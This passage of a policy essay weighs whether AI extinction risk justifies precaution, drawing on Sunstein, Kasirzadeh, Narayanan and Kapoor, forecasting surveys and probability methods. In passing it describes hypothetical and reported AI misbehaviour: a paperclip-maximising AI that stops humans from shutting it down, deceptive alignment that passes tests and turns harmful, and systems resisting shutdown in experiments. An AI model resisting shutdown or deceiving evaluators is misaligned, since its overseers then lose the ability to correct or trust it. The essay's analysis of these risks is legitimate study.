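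Fisher's condition about learning is harder to meet for AI than for forests. The botanists can study the trees while the trees are standing. If people can learn about advanced AI only by building it, a pause would teach them nothing about it, as if the town had given up $4 million to wait for a report that never comes. This is a serious objection to an open-ended halt. It is weaker against a slowdown in which researchers keep studying existing systems, because they would still learn something, though how much they would learn about more capable systems is uncertain.

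### Where the last chance to correct lies

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an AI catastrophe, decisive and accumulative. The last chance to prevent disaster comes at a different stage in each.

On Kasirzadeh's decisive route, a single extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster. Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, factories and power stations, because more resources mean more paperclips, and it stops people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. Each gain makes the next one easier and leaves people less able to intervene. Kasirzadeh sees nothing that would limit the AI in the way that starvation limits the number of predators when prey runs out.

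In this scenario, the last chance to stop the system comes before it does any unmistakable harm. Once the system can prevent people from shutting it down, noticing the problem no longer helps, and until then it may simply have performed well. The chance might end when a company finishes training the system, or later, when customers connect it to the machines and bank accounts it needs. Nobody can name the date in advance. Engineers must also deflect the asteroid early, 25 years before it hits, but astronomers can calculate when it will arrive.

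The accumulative route has no single cause. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse and people riot. Because of years of disinformation, they don't trust each other enough to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a joint response.

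People in this scenario get many chances to correct course. They can patch a hacked refrigerator or retrain workers who have lost their jobs. Kasirzadeh claims that these harms make one another worse and weaken society's ability to correct itself, until society collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed. She describes the cyberattack as the tipping point. But the last good chance to prevent collapse must have come earlier, when the grids could still have failed without everything else failing too. People at the time might not have recognized that chance despite having many warnings, because each warning seemed to be about something smaller than the end of civilization.

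Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. They would look for signs that the combined damage was nearing a critical threshold. She doesn't try to locate the thresholds, and she accepts that such monitoring needs a lot of development.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is more convincing about severity than about irreversibility. She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, pointing to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse could be worldwide, but not that it would be permanent. The economies that Covid-19 disrupted mostly recovered. Survivors of a much worse collapse might take centuries to rebuild,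 but that would not be extinction. Her definition of an existential risk also covers an unrecoverable decline, so she doesn't have to show that everyone would die, but she does have to explain why recovery would fail, and the scenario doesn't really do so.

Gradual displacement, in which AI takes over people's roles until nobody in power needs them, is a harder case for the critics than Kasirzadeh's blackout. Factories can keep running and shops can stay full while people lose the votes, wages and jobs they could have used to force a change. Their last chance to correct course comes while they still have enough of that power to succeed, and daily life at that point may be better than it has ever been.

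### Whether warnings will come in time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to notice dangerous AI systems early. They imagine a robot sent to the store to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organizations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones, so an AI without common sense would fail long before anyone gave it much power.

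This is a good answer to the usual paperclip story but a weaker one to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and turns harmful once it has enough power. An early test is useful only if behavior in the test predicts behavior when the stakes are higher, and a deceptive system would deliberately make its test behavior misleading.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that AI also helps people detect deception, that developers can examine a system's internal workings, and that other defenses, such as financial controls and well-protected infrastructure, remain if one fails. They may be right. But catching a deceptive system before it does any damage is what Wildavsky called anticipation, so relying on it here means no longer relying on trial and error.

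Speed also matters, because developers need time between a small failure and a large one to use what they have learned. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself in a repeating loop within two to ten years. It thinks this would produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer apply. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* grants that the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, but argues that gradual effects at first would not make AI a normal technology.

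Narayanan and Kapoor concede that safety regulation might be harder if people adopted AI so rapidly that regulators couldn't intervene until it was too late, though they had seen no such adoption in consequential tasks. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. Their case for survivable warnings is therefore strongest for civilian products that spread slowly. Some warnings have come. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute announced serious failures to contain AI agents that summer, none of which was anything like a final error.

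*Warning Shots*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people tend not to act without a warning. Its author had ignored what they knew about their unhealthy habits until a routine blood test showed high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat, and then changed almost immediately. That's a fair point about human nature, but this warning came from a test for a risk that doctors already understood and could measure before the patient fell ill. A heart attack would also have been a warning, but some people don't survive one. An AI system that hides its intentions is dangerous partly because tests might find nothing wrong.

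### Whether resilience is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm, which takes a good deal of work in advance. They recommend early warning systems, whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting by companies, and stronger defenses against the attacks that AI might assist. They think these measures would help however AI develops, and people who fear extinction have little reason to object to them.

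They also recommend some measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as encouraging companies to release open models, which anyone can download and run. They write that governments should pursue such measures cautiously and be readier to change course if AI develops differently. But a government that changes course can only stop future releases, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. In the forest example, publishing a powerful model is more like clearing the trees than waiting for the botanists.

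Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting powerful AI to a few companies concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed when one widely used model has a flaw. Concentrated power can also be very hard to undo. This is another case with irreversible losses on both sides, and the theory of option value can't settle it without some estimate of how large and how likely each loss is.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, by far the most speculative risk it discusses. By speculative it means that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares this uncertainty to the case of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. The paper uses this point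 to caution against drastic policies, but the same point supports a delay that does little harm, since waiting is valuable when research may soon show whether a danger is real. The comparison makes the case for delay look stronger than it is, because astronomers could measure YR4 without bringing it closer, while research on misalignment may advance the AI that poses the risk.

In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies can release. They object, in a passage Stephen Downes quotes on his website, that such measures tend to restrict activity because of "anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones". This objection is sensible for most technologies, but for extinction it has the same flaw as Thierer's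 demand for evidence of actual harm, unless "demonstrated" covers laboratory experiments, such as one showing that a system resists being switched off. The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and that reluctance is a problem for anyone who expects governments to learn from small disasters.

*Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) replies bluntly that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Nobody could recover from extinction or learn from it, so any learning has to happen beforehand. In general, the worse the worst possible error is, the more analysis and planning a society should do before it starts. Wildavsky's defenders can answer that a society that avoids every untested step keeps the hazards it already has, including diseases it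 might have cured. That is a strong argument against treating every error as fatal, but it doesn't explain how anyone would recover from a fatal one.

Resilience may still help prevent extinction. A power grid that survives a cyberattack might stop Kasirzadeh's chain of disasters at the first step, and a supplier that refuses to sell dangerous materials could thwart a terrorist with an AI assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same defenses would protect against a misaligned system. Those defenses might work if the system were only somewhat more capable than the people defending against it. But it's hard to be confident in any defense that people have to operate after a system that could outwit everyone starts to misbehave.

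The 2026 essay calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Irreversibility alone can't justify such a ban. In the town's case, if the botanists had only a 1 percent chance of finding something, waiting would be worth about 20.2 and clearing the forest would still be worth 24, even though the loss of the forest would be just as permanent. A more valuable find could make waiting the better choice again, and extinction is a far larger loss than any forest. But the essay also says that extinction or total disempowerment could be more likely than not, and for someone who believes that, the case for a ban depends little on option value.

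## Whether a probability can be put on AI extinction

People don't need a special principle to favor drastic precautions if they think AI will probably kill everyone, or to ignore most of them if they put the chance at one in a trillion. Most people fall in between, and many doubt that anyone can estimate the chance at all. Whether they are right matters for the exception because Sunstein uses maximin, the worst-case rule, only when nobody can supply a probability.

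### From risk to ignorance

The division into risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance leaves out a common case, in which officials know only that a probability lies within a range. In his article on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and he calls uncertainty without any range pure uncertainty. If 10 million people face a hazard that kills between one in 40,000 and one in 20,000 of them, officials can expect between 250 and 500 deaths but can't say which figure is closer. The categories have no sharp boundaries, since a range of 1.99 to 2 percent is practically a known risk and a range of 1 to 99 percent is practically no information.

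Officials can sometimes decide under bounded uncertainty without narrowing the range of probabilities. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above the break-even probability of one in 10,000. Officials who know that the chance is between 1 and 5 percent should take the measure, because the whole range is above break-even. But if they know only that the chance is between one in a billion and 5 percent, the range includes probabilities on both sides of break-even, and they can't decide this way. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for bounded uncertainty, but he thinks it can't help when a technology's costs might be anything from nothing to human extinction, its benefits might be just as varied, and nobody has probabilities for either.

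One way to get a probability is to treat every possibility as equally likely, which philosophers call the Principle of Insufficient Reason. Sunstein rejects it as arbitrary. With AI, the same facts give different answers depending on how the possibilities are listed. The chance of extinction is a half if the possibilities are "extinction" and "no extinction", but a third if they are extinction, stagnation and prosperity.

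Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. Nobody can estimate it by counting past cases, and he doesn't see what evidence could support a more subjective estimate. But if these were the only candidates, the uncertainty would hardly matter, because even a 10 percent chance of horrific harm justifies a great deal of precaution. The uncertainty that matters for policy is whether the probability might be a thousandth of a percent or less.

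### Whether uncertainty is real

Economists who deny that Knightian uncertainty exists would say that Sunstein gives up on probabilities too early. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. For instance, a county that approves the pesticide is acting as if the chance of poisoned groundwater is below about 8.2 percent, even if its officials say they don't know the chance.

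Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from his dogs' choices about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. An inferred probability describes whoever made the choice, not how likely the danger is. He also cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who noted that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would consider acting on the answer.

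Friedman's point still counts somewhat against anyone who hopes to avoid the question, because a government is making a bet whether it leaves AI alone or halts it. But that doesn't help it decide which bet to make.

Sunstein also concedes to the economists that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually estimate at least a probability range, such as between 1 and 5 percent. He adds that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them. He doesn't say outright that AI extinction is one, but his rhetorical question about the percentages suggests he thinks so.

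### When maximin makes sense

The best-known defense of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it to work out which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Rawls thought the rule was unusual and fitted only special situations. It works best when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
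- The chooser cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. In his example, you will either receive $100 or be shot under one option, and either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist under the other. If you have no idea how likely the shooting is, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk. Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, and he thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions.

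The most damaging objection to this argument is that it is trivial. If people can remove a danger of catastrophe while giving up almost nothing they care about, they obviously should. Hard cases involve real losses. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A precaution drastic enough to eliminate those cases therefore fails Rawls's condition that people care little about the gains they give up, so his argument doesn't support it.

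Economists also objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of something terrible. The other offers a 60 percent chance of something very bad and a 40 percent chance of something just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option, which seems crazy. Sunstein answers that the example supplies probabilities, whereas maximin is meant for situations where nobody has them. He accepts that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of a disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, a rule that ignores how small those numbers are may well lead them to a bad decision. A critic who can show that the chance of extinction from AI is below some tiny number therefore has a good argument against maximin, even without knowing the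 exact figure.

Maximin also has trouble when there are many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society facing as many as a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards, each expensive to eliminate, along with others that are merely very bad but up to 90 percent likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the potentially catastrophic hazards and have nothing left for harms that are very likely to happen.

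### Sunstein's verdict on AI

In place of Rawls's conditions, Sunstein ends up asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by following maximin. He thinks officials can often answer both questions, at least roughly, without probabilities. Maximin is a bad guide when the possible loss is trivial and the possible gain is large, as in the altered pesticide table. It looks much better when the possible loss is a matter of life and death and the possible gain is modest.

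He says decision theory can't settle the hardest cases, so somebody has to make a judgment. He judges that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". His examples include AI, pandemics and climate change. The measures will help people sleep at night, he writes, and "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it".

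This is consistent with his warning about AI's extraordinary gains if strong protective measures stop short of eliminating the worst case. A permanent worldwide ban might come close to eliminating it, but would also give up most of what AI could do for medicine, which is a very large loss under Sunstein's second question. Requiring companies to test their most capable models and guard them against theft would preserve most of the gains, so the same question counts much less against that requirement. His verdict therefore supports some precautions on AI, but not all of them. He doesn't say how large a loss is too large, so people who agree with everything in his article could still disagree about a two-year pause.

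Sunstein also cautions that the examples in earlier arguments like his now look badly out of date. Gardiner applied maximin to genetically modified crops, and Elster applied it to nuclear power. Someone applying the rule to AI might look just as mistaken in 20 years, though nobody would be alive to correct the record if the worst case happened.

### Why the usual methods fail

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, have made the most detailed case against using extinction probabilities in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

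Induction means counting similar cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested counting animal extinctions, past upheavals such as the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

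Even plentiful data may not produce a reliable probability of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, which found a regular pattern in how much rarer deadlier attacks were. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. But the pattern holds over only three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the calculation extends it over seven more. If the trend bent very slightly downward, the probability could be a thousand times smaller. Titotal doesn't recommend taking the number seriously. A similar calculation for AI would have worse data, because AI has killed far fewer people than terrorists have.

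Deduction means deriving the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency varies with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

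That leaves subjective judgment. People often trust a forecaster's unexplained judgment because of a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor show that a track record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ for only 1 percent of events, and even those differences barely affect their scores. Under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, their average scores differ by roughly one part in 10,000. Random variation in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 10,000 squared, or 100 million,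 forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion.

This is a very good argument against treating someone's success at predicting elections as a reason to trust her estimate of extinction risk, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such estimates are, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and partly because the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. They set aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a view about how to decide when nobody knows the probability, and supporters of the catastrophe exception don't share it.

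### What forecasters have said

The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgments was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and strong records on shorter-term questions, spent months trying to change each other's minds, mostly without success. The institute also surveyed college graduates. The answers below are estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as reported by Narayanan and Kapoor and by titotal.

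| Who answered | How they answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | Percentage | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Percentage | 0.38% |
| College graduates, main survey | Percentage | 2% |
| College graduates, follow-up survey | "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events | 1 in 30 million |

People also disagreed widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. In another survey that titotal describes, AI experts' answers about extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. The tournament predates most of what people now know about AI, so its estimates are not a guide to current opinion, but they still show how widely such estimates can vary.

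The most troubling answers came from the college graduates, whose median estimate fell by a factor of 600,000 when researchers told them that the chance of being killed by lightning is one in 300,000 and asked for odds instead of a percentage. Titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. The lightning example may have pulled people toward tiny numbers, but percentages may also have pulled them toward large ones, since people rarely use percentages below 1 in daily life. At least one of the two medians must be wildly wrong, and the surveys can't show which. AI experts have thought harder about the question, but they also answered in percentages, which may have raised their estimates too.

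Titotal gives another example of how saying "a few percent" out of modesty can greatly overstate a risk. A friend who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't happen, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

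Defenders of forecasting accept that the numbers are rough but argue that words are worse, because a reader can't tell whether a "negligible" risk means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Numbers also show where people disagree. If a cyberattack using AI shut down the American power grid for a day, someone who had put the chance of extinction at one in a million might move to one in a thousand, while someone who had expected the attack might move only from 10 to 10.2 percent. Forecasts can also change as evidence arrives. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 was 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were confidently ruling it out.

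The Ukraine forecast is impressive, but forecasters could watch troop movements and learned within months whether they were right. It is better evidence that people can forecast the steps that might lead to an AI catastrophe than that they can forecast extinction itself. Both sides more or less agree on this. The defenders say that identifying the warning signs matters more than the details of extinction estimates, and Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Narayanan and Kapoor are less consistent when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event, so it needs the kind of justification they demand from others.

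### Multiplying the ways to fail

Researchers have tried to improve on bare guesses, and one approach is to split the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, describe four:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
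- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one of these four layers works, so the probability of doom is the probability that all four fail. To calculate it, one multiplies the chance that science presents no barrier by the chance that a ban fails given that science presents no barrier, and so on for the other two layers. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, it is one in 10,000. To get below one in 1,000 with four equally reliable layers, each would need a more than 82 percent chance of working.

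These figures are only illustrations, but the method also tests the case for survival. Skeptics say that stories of destruction are speculative. Cappelen and colleagues reply that stories of survival are speculative too, and they raise a problem for each. AI keeps improving as it attracts more money and talent. A ban would need the whole world to agree, while every country has a reason to defect. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, perhaps more reliable than people can make it. They conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as unreasonable, since an optimist who is 90 percent sure of each layer gets a fairly small probability of extinction.

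Good forecasters have gone wrong before by multiplying probabilities. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he got by assuming a 50 percent chance at each of six stages. Titotal thinks Silver forgot that a candidate who survives one stage is probably strong enough to survive the next. Failures of AI safety may be connected in the same way. A race between countries that makes a ban impossible would probably also make companies careless about oversight. The philosophers' method allows for this, because each estimate assumes that the earlier layers have failed, but someone who forgets that assumption when supplying the numbers will underestimate the probability of doom.

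Another error makes the estimate too high. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four stories may leave out other ways to survive. For instance, there might be many superhuman systems, with the well-behaved ones restraining the rest. In their published response, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far off. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, but nobody has seen a species survive the arrival of superhuman AI.

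Their number is also based on a broader definition than the tournament's. It covers a few thousand years rather than the period to 2100, and it includes near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. A 5 percent probability under this definition could be consistent with a much lower chance that everyone dies this century.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, would widen the definition further to include a future in which people survive with unacceptably low wellbeing. She also doubts that a technical plateau would make humanity safe, because ordinary AI spread through many connected institutions might weaken society until a shock destroys it, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative route. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their definition of a plateau excludes AI capable of causing extinction over hundreds of years. This definition protects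 the model from her objection, but it makes a plateau much less likely than it first seems, since progress could stop completely and still leave AI powerful enough to cause extinction.

Vredenburgh also argues that even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, officials taking precautions would have to decide which choice to apply them to. Suppose that each new AI model adds a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, and that a government takes precautions only when a choice carries a chance of 1 percent or more. No single release would reach the threshold, but after 100 releases the total chance would be about 9.5 percent. Officials will approve every release if they assess each one separately, but will want to stop the program if they assess it as a whole. The precautionary principle doesn't settle which approach is right.

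Cappelen and colleagues reply that officials should also count how each year of development makes the next year's more likely, because society comes to depend on AI. They add that the total risk must cross the threshold at some point, even if nobody can tell when. Their answer is sound in principle, but in practice an official needs a reason to stop at this release instead of the next one, and only an estimate for the whole program can supply it.

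### Describing disasters before pricing them

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the usual debate starts too late, because people have to identify possible AI disasters before they can assign probabilities to them, and no one has yet thought of many of these disasters. In Sunstein's terms this is ignorance, and they propose a way to reduce it.

Their model is an exercise that American insurers already do. Under a federal terrorism insurance program, the government sends insurers a detailed attack scenario, and the insurers estimate what they would have to pay. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive cesium from a street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It also specifies the wind and the neighborhoods downwind.

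Carpenter and colleagues want an agency to estimate the risk from AI repeatedly. The agency would write a specific story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The underwriters would also watch for real incidents and update their estimates of those. The agency would combine all of this into a new estimate of the total risk, publish it with the story, and then write another story. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to find a cheap nerve agent and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars.

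The mathematics comes from insurance, where the expected annual loss from a kind of disaster is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. A disaster that happens once in 200 years on average and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year. Analysts who rely on past events alone will miss most imagined disasters. If they count only a fifth of this expected loss, their estimate is $400 million a year too low. Carpenter and colleagues also think the exercise could calm exaggerated fears, because a story that has to be specific at every step may prove hard to believe.

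The method suits a subway attack better than extinction, because insurers can learn from smaller attacks, while extinction can happen only once and so has no observable frequency. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined loss can't be checked against reality. Their basic model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, which is unlikely if all the underwriters share the same fears or the same complacency, though they also consider what happens when underwriters are too anxious. However many stories the agency writes, its total leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined, so if the estimates for the listed disasters are right, the total is a lower bound.

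### Separating evidence from ignorance

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would ask experts for more than a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates why with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might guess that the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but it could be as low as 1/6, if the unseen faces are all blank, or as high as 4/6, if they all have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure, the share that the evidence supports, Belief, and the upper figure, the share that it doesn't rule out, Plausibility. The gap between them is ignorance.

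An expert on AI can split her confidence in the same way among catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. Lohn derives a probability from this by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who is 25 percent sure of catastrophe and 75 percent sure of safety gets 25 percent. So does one who is 0.1 percent sure of catastrophe, 0.3 percent sure of safety and otherwise has no idea. A policymaker would want to know how much of the expert's confidence went to ignorance, and the probability leaves that out.

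This may explain some of the disagreement about extinction. Lohn cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 percent and a group of worried experts put it at 25 percent. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, if the skeptics were about half sure that no catastrophe will happen and the worried group admitted to knowing almost nothing. They would then disagree about the evidence for safety rather than for danger. Nobody asked them the questions that would test this, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that they also differed in Belief.

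The result of his method for combining experts' estimates depends heavily on what the experts mean. Suppose one expert says she is 15 percent confident of a catastrophe, another says 20 percent, and their evidence is independent. If they mean that they are 85 and 80 percent confident of safety, multiplying their answers gives four combinations.

| | Second expert: catastrophe, 0.20 | Second expert: safety, 0.80 |
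|---|---|---|
| **First expert: catastrophe, 0.15** | 0.03, they agree | 0.12, they conflict |
| **First expert: safety, 0.85** | 0.17, they conflict | 0.68, they agree |

The conflicts add up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards them and rescales the rest, so the combined figure for catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 4.2 percent. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 3 percent and plausibility is 3 + 29, or 32 percent.

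Now suppose that the experts have no evidence for safety, and that the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent what they don't know. Catastrophe is left without support only if both experts' evidence fails, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. Belief is therefore 32 percent and Plausibility is 100 percent. The experts' numbers for catastrophe are the same as before, but the combined support for it has risen from about 4 percent to 32 percent.

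The 4.2 percent is lower than either expert's own figure because the calculation starts, in effect, from even odds, and so treats any estimate below 50 percent as evidence against catastrophe. Even odds are a doubtful starting point for extinction. An official who had thought the chance was one in a million ought to become more worried on hearing two well-informed people say 15 and 20 percent.

Plausibility also needs careful handling, since ignorance alone can make it high. A disaster that nobody has any evidence for or against has a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of 100 percent. Lohn suggests that these alarmingly large numbers may motivate more aggressive policy. If so, they could motivate aggressive policy for any scenario that nobody has studied, which is the kind of precaution Sunstein set out to attack in 2002. Lohn's more modest advice is better. He wants officials to keep asking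 for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe happening. He accepts that the answers will still be attempts to quantify the unknowable.

### What each classification implies

AI extinction is probably best described as bounded uncertainty, with a range so wide that it is close to pure uncertainty. The estimates differ by factors of hundreds or more and nobody can test them, so it isn't a known risk, but it isn't complete ignorance either, since everyone knows what extinction would mean even if nobody can list all the ways it might happen. The survival stories offer a rough upper bound on the probability, and adding up the described disasters could offer a rough lower bound, but both would depend on judgment. Read strictly, Thierer's test requires a high probability, so AI fails it in most of these categories. Sunstein's exception can apply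 without a high probability, provided that the scenario is credible.

| Classification | What would put AI extinction there | What Sunstein's exception implies | What Thierer's test implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Similar past cases or a tested theory, as with asteroids | Multiply the probability by the harm, perhaps with a premium for catastrophe | Precaution only if the probability is high |
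| Bounded uncertainty, narrow range | Defensible limits, such as 1 to 5 percent | Take precautions that are worth their cost even at the bottom of the range | Precaution only if the whole range is high |
| Bounded uncertainty, very wide range | Limits that run from almost zero to several percent or more | Weigh how bad the worst case is against what the precaution gives up | No precaution, since the probability may be tiny |
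| Pure uncertainty | A credible catastrophe with no defensible limits | Use maximin if the precaution gives up little; otherwise make a judgment | No precaution, since nobody can show a high probability |
| Ignorance | Dangers that nobody has described | Maximin has nothing to compare, so pay for research and keep options open | No precaution, since the harm isn't tangible |

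## How plausible a catastrophe must be before the exception applies

The word "speculative" has at least four meanings, and a scenario can be speculative in one of them and well supported in the others. Opponents of AI regulation often use the word to argue that extinction isn't credible enough for Sunstein's exception. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) quotes a 2019 example from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which argued that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.

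### Four meanings of "speculative"

Sometimes it means that nobody can give a defensible probability for the danger. This was true of the county's new pesticide, even if chemists could have explained how it might reach the groundwater. Sunstein and Gardiner wouldn't disqualify a danger for this reason, because they designed their worst-case rules for situations without probabilities. Thierer's test would disqualify it, because nobody can show that such a harm is highly probable.

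It can also mean that nothing like the danger has ever happened. In 1944 no single bomb had destroyed a city, but the physicists building one had good reason to think it would. Of the critics' wordings, only Thierer's demand for evidence of actual harm would exclude a danger merely because it is unprecedented, and his later phrase, "concrete potential harm", would not.

A more serious complaint is that nobody can say how the harm would come about. If someone claims that a new paint will make humanity sterile but can't describe how it could, a government can reasonably ignore him. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version of the precautionary principle that applies only when there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading to catastrophe. A known mechanism isn't always necessary. Doctors had strong statistical evidence that smoking causes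 lung cancer well before they understood how. But statistical evidence requires many cases, and nobody could study even one case of human extinction. For a catastrophe without precedent, a mechanism is close to the only evidence available, so the case for applying the exception is very weak without one.

Finally, "speculative" may just mean far off. But astronomers who calculate that an asteroid will hit Earth in 30 years aren't speculating.

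The table shows whether each meaning would disqualify a scenario. Some entries are inferences from how the writers worded their conditions.

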